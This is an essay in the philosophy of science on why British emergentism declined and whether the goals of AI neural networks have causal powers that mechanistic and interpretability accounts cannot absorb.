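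Hilbert and Sartenaer consider the most damaging criticism to be that nobody had given a convincing reason to believe in emergence. They class it as philosophical, but its force depends on what scientists can explain. In 1911 anyone who suspected a special chemical force could point to the gap Nernst had described, but after 1927 physicists were closing it. The complaint that there was no evidence for emergence was therefore much stronger in 1939 than in 1911, even if the critic never mentioned the physicists' work on hydrogen.

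Hilbert and Sartenaer also argue that present-day emergentists worry about Kim's arguments and not about quantum mechanics, but this is an exaggeration. Hendry's case rests on how chemists use Schrödinger's equation, and Hilbert and Sartenaer themselves list several authors who connect quantum mechanics with emergence.

The dates are also a problem for McLaughlin's account. He says that quantum mechanics took some time to influence biology, and that emergentism declined quickly once it did. But Avery's experiments on bacterial DNA (1944) and Watson and Crick's structure of DNA (1953) came too late to have caused a decline in the 1930s. Only the quantum theory of the bond came early enough, and in 1929 hydrogen was still its only quantitative success.

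The emergentists continued to publish after 1925. Wheeler published a book on emergent evolution in 1928, Alfred North Whitehead's *Process and Reality* appeared in 1929, and Morgan and the American philosopher Roy Wood Sellars both published further work in 1933. Many biologists continued to hold similar views under the name of organicism. As late as 1986, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry wrote that higher-level forces, including mental and social ones, envelop and supersede those of physics. McLaughlin considers Sperry one of the last members of the British tradition.

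The movement may also have ended without being refuted, because nobody younger took it up. British emergentism in the 1920s depended on very few people. When Broad's book came out, Morgan was 73 and Alexander was 66, and both died in the 1930s. Broad lived until 1971 but wrote mostly on other subjects.

In the Soviet Union, politics ended the debate over emergence, rather than science or philosophy. McLaughlin mentions that the followers of the philosopher Abram Deborin, who believed that new forms emerge in nature, won a long debate with the mechanists. In January 1931, after Stalin had condemned both sides, the Central Committee of the Communist Party stopped the debate.

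McLaughlin's thesis is unproven as a historical claim. Hilbert and Sartenaer have the better documented case, although they show more clearly that philosophers attacked emergentism than that these attacks ended it. McLaughlin's thesis holds up well for chemistry if it is read as a claim about justification. By 1933, when James and Coolidge calculated the strength of the bond in the hydrogen molecule to within one per cent, anyone who knew their work had a good reason to stop believing in a force common to all chemical bonds, but much less reason to give up vital forces. Someone who gave up both because of Pepper's dilemma would have been right about chemical forces, but for a poor reason.

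### What the archives could show

Hilbert and Sartenaer searched published work, and people do not always publish their reasons for losing interest in a subject. Private papers could reveal more. Broad's are at Trinity College, Cambridge, Morgan's at the University of Bristol, and Alexander's at the John Rylands Library in Manchester.

The best evidence for McLaughlin would be a letter or lecture from the decade after 1927 in which an emergentist gave up a chemical example because physicists had explained it. A change in the examples emergentists used would also support him. The quantum theory of the bond threatened Broad's example of silver chloride but not his example of the smell of ammonia. If the theory influenced the emergentists, chemical examples should have disappeared from their writing during the 1930s while examples involving sensations remained. If philosophical criticism ended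 the movement, both kinds should have become less common together, since Pepper's dilemma applies equally to each. A historian could count the examples in Morgan's books of 1923 and 1933, and in the philosophy journals of those years.

Editors' letters and readers' reports would be useful for Hilbert and Sartenaer's side. They could show whether philosophers turned down work on emergence, and whether the reasons they gave concerned logic, metaphysics in general or recent physics.

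Broad's own later opinion would be especially valuable, but neither McLaughlin nor Hilbert and Sartenaer cite anything he wrote after 1925. He had a chance to comment in 1959, when he replied to his critics in the Library of Living Philosophers' *C.D. Broad*. Their essays cover topics including time, psychical research, perception, ethics and free will. William Kneale wrote about mental events and epiphenomenalism, the view that such events have no effects, so Broad's reply to him is a natural place to look for second thoughts about emergence in the mind. For chemistry, the notes of students who heard Broad lecture in Cambridge in the 1930s may be more useful, since they could show whether he still used silver chloride as an example.

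## Whether the goals of AI systems have powers that mechanistic accounts cannot absorb

Engineers can get a computer program to pursue a goal without specifying how. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which takes in numbers and puts out a number. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the network does well at some task. A language model is a large neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. People often find it natural to say that a network trained to play chess wants to win, although no single unit wants anything.

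Someone who says that such a goal has a power of its own might mean any of three things:

1. The goal makes the units depart from the rule by which they compute their outputs.
2. A description in terms of goals explains something that a description of the units leaves out.
3. Nobody can yet explain the network's behaviour in terms of its units.

Only the claim that goals make a network's units depart from their rule resembles belief in a configurational force. Goals could be useful in explanations, and networks could be baffling, even if every unit always followed its rule.

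### What a goal would have to do to a unit

A typical unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, has the output

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, b is a constant and f is a fixed function. A common choice for f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, b is 0.1, and the inputs are 1.5 and 0.6, then the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1, so the output should be 1.00.

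Now suppose that the unit belongs to a network that is trying to win at chess, and that an engineer reads off an output of 1.07. The residue is

r = y(observed) − f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) = 0.07

The engineer would first suspect rounding. Chips that run neural networks often keep only eight binary digits of each number, and at that precision the available values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. The two multiplications and two additions could together produce an error of about 0.01, which is too small to be the explanation. Chips sometimes also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, but repeating the operations in the same order should reproduce the output exactly. The engineer would next suspect a hardware fault. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a digit in a computer's memory, but such an error would not recur on another chip.

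The engineer also has to check the inputs and weights, because a goal normally influences a unit through them. If the position on the board lowers x₁ to 0.2, the sum becomes −0.04 and the output changes to zero, but r is still zero. Training for a different goal would change the weights, and r would again stay at zero.

A configurational power would produce a residue on every chip while the unit was part of a network with the goal. The residue would disappear when the unit received the same numbers by itself or in a network of the same size with scrambled weights, much as the extra pull in the triangle disappears when one particle leaves.

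If r is always zero, the behaviour of the whole network follows from its parts. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so anyone who has the weights and the input can calculate the final output layer by layer. Broad's archangel could do this without first watching the network at work. Language models usually pick each word at random, using probabilities that the network has computed, so a goal might instead interfere by biasing those choices. But the random numbers normally come from another program, and an engineer who records its starting value can reproduce every choice.

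*The case for neurons* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2024) describes how chip makers verify both the design and the finished chip, so that it behaves exactly as specified, and how error correction suppresses deviations. The paper also points out that strong emergence would imply deviations, since a new causal power has to make a difference to what the system does next.

This evidence has a gap like the one in the physiologists' evidence against vital forces. Manufacturers test chips rather than networks with goals, so they could miss a force that begins only when a network has a goal. Transistors are also either on or off, so an additional force on the electrons inside one affects the output only if it is strong enough to switch the transistor. If an output has no residue, a tiny additional force may still have acted on the electrons, but it did not affect the output.

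### Software that controls electrons

Some physicists do say that software has causal powers. Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, argue that "abstract entities have causal powers" and that physics by itself is not causally complete. By abstract entities they mean algorithms, programs and data. Other programs translate an algorithm into machine code, which sets the voltages on the computer's transistors. When the voltage on a transistor's gate passes a threshold, current flows. Ellis and Drossel represent this as an extra term in the Hamiltonian of the electrons:

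H_V(t) = Σ eV(rᵢ, t)

where e is the charge of an electron and V is the voltage at the position rᵢ of electron i at time t. The program determines V, so on their view it also determines where the electrons go.

This term is ordinary electrical energy, though it may look like the W of the triangle. It is added separately only because the rest of the Hamiltonian covers the electrons and ions in the transistor but not the charges that produce the voltage. If a physicist includes those charges, the term becomes a sum over pairs of particles.

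Ellis and Drossel rely mainly on a counterfactual: if someone had loaded a different program, different currents would have flowed. This is true, but a computer with a different program also has different charges in its memory, so the counterfactual doesn't show that the program does anything beyond what the charges do. An anonymous referee raised much the same objection. Ellis and Drossel answered that the computer's logical levels drive the physical ones, which is the claim the referee had questioned.

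They also accept that once the program and all its data are in memory, the outcome is "uniquely determined". Their examples of indeterminacy concern earlier events or outside inputs. The state of an empty computer does not determine which program someone will load, and an aircraft's landing system cannot predict the gusts its sensors will record. The weights of a neural network depend on which training examples the engineers use and in what order. One can include the programmer, the weather or the training data among the causes, but none of them changes f.

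Ellis and Drossel also doubt that the standard quantum equation fully describes electrons in a warm transistor. If they are right, this limitation applies equally to a pocket calculator and a network with goals.

*Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) calls the computer "a convincing case of strong emergence", because nobody could deduce a program's branching logic from the basic Hamiltonian alone. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) repeats that algorithms and data shape what happens at the quantum level through constraints. But the program in a computer's memory is part of the computer's state, and the Hamiltonian does not specify that state, just as it does not for ethanol.

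### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and the biologist Michael Levin (2024) looked for unexpected abilities in much simpler programs. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, they took 100 numbers in random order and had each number, which they called a cell, move by its own rule. Under one rule, "bubble", a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are out of order. Under another, "selection", a cell has a target position, at first the far left, and moves there if the number in that position is larger.

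When cells following the two rules were mixed at random, the array still sorted itself, but cells with the same rule gathered together on the way. The share of cells next to one of their own kind started at 50 per cent, peaked at 72 per cent about 42 per cent of the way through, and returned to 50 per cent by the end. Neither rule lets a cell detect which rule its neighbour follows. In a control where both labels stood for the same rule, the share peaked at 65 per cent, so the real effect is smaller than it first appears.

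Zhang and colleagues suggest that the selection cells in a mixed array get to their places first and stay bunched together until the others catch up. An array of selection cells needs about 1,100 swaps to sort itself, while an array of bubble cells needs about 2,450. Experiments with repeated numbers, where cells of one kind can stay together without spoiling the order, fit this explanation.

The cells also seemed to work around obstacles. When some cells were "frozen", so that they could not move as their rule required, bubble-sort arrays more often became temporarily less sorted before improving. An index of this backtracking rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, although the rule contains no step for detecting a frozen cell. Zhang and colleagues take this as a minimal form of pursuing a goal, but they write that "there is no magic here, of course", since everything that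 happens is a consequence of the rules.

Levin has since gone further, proposing in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* that non-physical patterns enter the physical world, and can do so even in deterministic algorithms. This comes closer than anything in Ellis and Drossel to saying that goals interfere with computation. But Levin defines a cause as the most insightful explanation of why one thing happened and not another, and adds that changing the cause would have changed the effect. A pattern can meet both conditions without altering any step of the computation. Similarly, arithmetic explains why a grandmother cannot share 20 sweets equally among three children (an example that Ellis and Drossel borrow), even though the number 20 exerts no force on the sweets.

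So none of these authors claims that a goal makes a unit's output differ from what its rule prescribes, and perhaps nobody else does either.

### What explanations in terms of goals add

Many people think that goals explain something that a list of weights does not, and the philosopher David Chalmers defends this view in detail. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) grants that one might in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm and its surroundings. But he thinks that people might not be able to follow such an explanation, that it would not show why the system acted, and that it would miss generalisations. For example, two chess programs with entirely different weights may both protect the queen, and someone who looks only at the weights would miss what the programs have in common.

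Chalmers wants researchers to work out a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that a war has begun or aiming to start one. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. He proposes a "thought log", a running list of the system's goals and how likely it thinks various things are. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he uses "goal" so broadly that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

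This view fits easily with a complete mechanistic account. Chalmers describes the task as working out a system's goals from the computational facts about it and relevant facts about its environment. One principle he mentions is that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. Goals identified in this way are patterns in what the units do, so they can hardly make the units do something else. He also says that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better.

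Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter standard for calling anything in a network emergent. There must be a higher-level variable G that predicts the system's behaviour and "screens off" the details, meaning that someone who knows G gains nothing by learning them. If m stands for all the weights and activations (the outputs of the units), the condition is

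P(behaviour | G, m) = P(behaviour | G)

In fluid dynamics, the higher-level description is nearly enough on its own, since engineers can predict the flow of water in a pipe from its pressure and density without following any molecules. A configurational force, by contrast, would make the lower-level description incomplete. Krakauer and colleagues suggest only that the higher-level description, G, might be enough, not that the lower-level description, m, leaves anything out.

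They find the evidence for such variables in language models suggestive but incomplete. Their best-known example is a network that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of legal moves. Researchers found a description of the board in its activations, but others argued that this supposed model of the board was a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network relied on it was weak. Chalmers is more impressed, because when researchers altered the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network's moves changed accordingly.

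Krakauer and colleagues also criticise a popular use of "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. The apparent jump may come from the scoring. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. The three scores then correspond to p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, a much steadier improvement. Whichever measure is better, a sudden gain in ability is not evidence that a unit has broken its rule.

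### A language model finds its way across a grid

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of AI systems by their internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to explain a goal in this way. A language model had to reach a goal square on a two-dimensional grid with obstacles. The researchers varied the size of the grid, the density of the obstacles and the structure of the goals, and compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. On an open grid, for instance, an agent that starts five squares west and three squares south of its goal needs at least eight moves and has 56 routes of that length.

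The model's performance depended on the task's difficulty and held up when the researchers changed the task without changing its difficulty. The researchers also trained probes, small programs that extract information from a network's activations. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. When the model reasoned before moving, its activations came to contain less information about the grid's layout and more about the next move.

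These results are better evidence of what information the model has than of what goals it has. An agent that had to avoid the goal square would also need information about the square's location. Chalmers points out more generally that probes work for belief-like states but do not obviously extend to goals. Finding a map in the network also does not explain how the network uses it to choose a move.

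Finding a plan in a network also does not show that the network uses it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about the future may merely help predict the present word. The evidence of planning would be better if changing the supposed plan changed both the final result and the steps leading to it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, did an experiment of this kind for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" were present before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word as the plan, Claude ended its line with that word in about 70 per cent of the poems. Ending a line on a particular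 word is a very modest goal, but when the researchers changed that goal, the earlier words in the line changed too.

Even so, they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also wrote, in a passage that Krakauer and colleagues quote, that a faithful description of the model apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Chalmers says that nobody yet has broad and reliable techniques for finding a system's beliefs and goals, and he expects the project to take decades. So it seems true that nobody can yet explain such behaviour in full.

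Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of the network with a simplified version that is easier to interpret but does not reproduce the activations exactly. This difference measures how much their description misses. It is not the r of the two-input unit, because the network itself still follows its rule.

Researchers can also control a model's behaviour without understanding it. They can often make a model more truthful, or more willing to refuse requests, by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this may suppress unwanted behaviour without changing the underlying computation.

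### The argument from the history of chemistry

The history of the chemical bond might seem to show what will happen to goals. The argument would go like this:

1. Before 1927 nobody could explain chemical bonds by the laws of particles, and some philosophers inferred that compounds have fundamental powers of their own.
2. Physicists then explained bonds by laws they had learned from atoms, and the inference lost its support.
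3. Today nobody can fully explain the goal-directed behaviour of large networks by their units, and someone might infer that goals have fundamental powers.
4. The two situations are alike in the ways that matter.
5. So a mechanistic account will probably absorb goals too, and we should not believe in such powers now.

The argument does not depend on what actually ended British emergentism.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Broad did not know what law governed the electrons in silver chloride, so he could reasonably suspect that it included something special to compounds. Engineers know the rule for every unit in a network because they wrote it. Their position is closer to that of Dirac in 1929, who had the laws of chemistry but could not solve the equations. So the case against rule-breaking goals is stronger than the analogy suggests, because we can reject them by looking at the program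 and checking its outputs, without relying on history.

The remaining difficulty with molecules is mostly calculation, whereas a neural network's behaviour is easy to calculate by running the network, but hard to describe briefly enough for a person to follow. Mechanistic accounts therefore absorbed the goals of AI systems from the start if "absorb" means "calculate", but the history of chemistry is less encouraging if it means "explain in a way people can understand". Chemists still disagree about why electrons gather in covalent bonds, even in molecules whose energies they can calculate accurately.

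One success is also a weak basis for a prediction. Laplace proposed that after s successes in n attempts, the probability of success next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For one success in one attempt, this gives two-thirds. But in the nineteenth century many physicists tried and failed to derive electromagnetism from the mechanics of an invisible medium, the ether, and physicists came to accept electromagnetism as fundamental. Counting that failure as well lowers the probability to one-half. The formula is crude. Still, its result depends heavily on which episodes one counts, and this is a good reason not to rely on a single one.

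Talking about goals would still be useful even if we had a complete mechanistic explanation of them. Hendry points out that chemists still rely on structure in their explanations. They kept the idea of a bond after giving up the idea of a special chemical force. Engineers could likewise accept that every unit in a chess program follows its rule and still find "it is trying to win" the most useful description of the program.

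### Whether any of this applies to experience

The quantum theory of the bond did not affect Broad's claim about the smell of ammonia. Similarly, an engineer could account for every number in a network without showing whether the network feels anything. Chalmers thinks there may be no gap between the computational facts and a system's goals if we define goals by what the system does, but that there is a much more serious gap between those facts and consciousness. Logging a system's conscious states would require a scientific theory of how such states arise.

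Kleiner and Ludwig call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a conscious system develops differently from what a theory that leaves consciousness out would predict. In their example, a heavy box in the boot changes how a car moves, so a theory of the car's motion has to include it, but the theory can ignore the colour of the seats. They argue that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, an AI system running on present-day chips cannot be conscious, because manufacturers have designed the chips to suppress any difference consciousness would make.

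They defend the assumption that consciousness is like the box as plausible, but do not claim to have shown it. One reason they give is that experiments on consciousness rely on people's reports, which would be poor evidence if consciousness had no influence on them. Someone who thinks consciousness is simply a certain kind of computation can reply that it influences reports as any computation does, with every chip following its specification. On that view, one would expect a residue of zero in a conscious machine as well as in an unconscious one.
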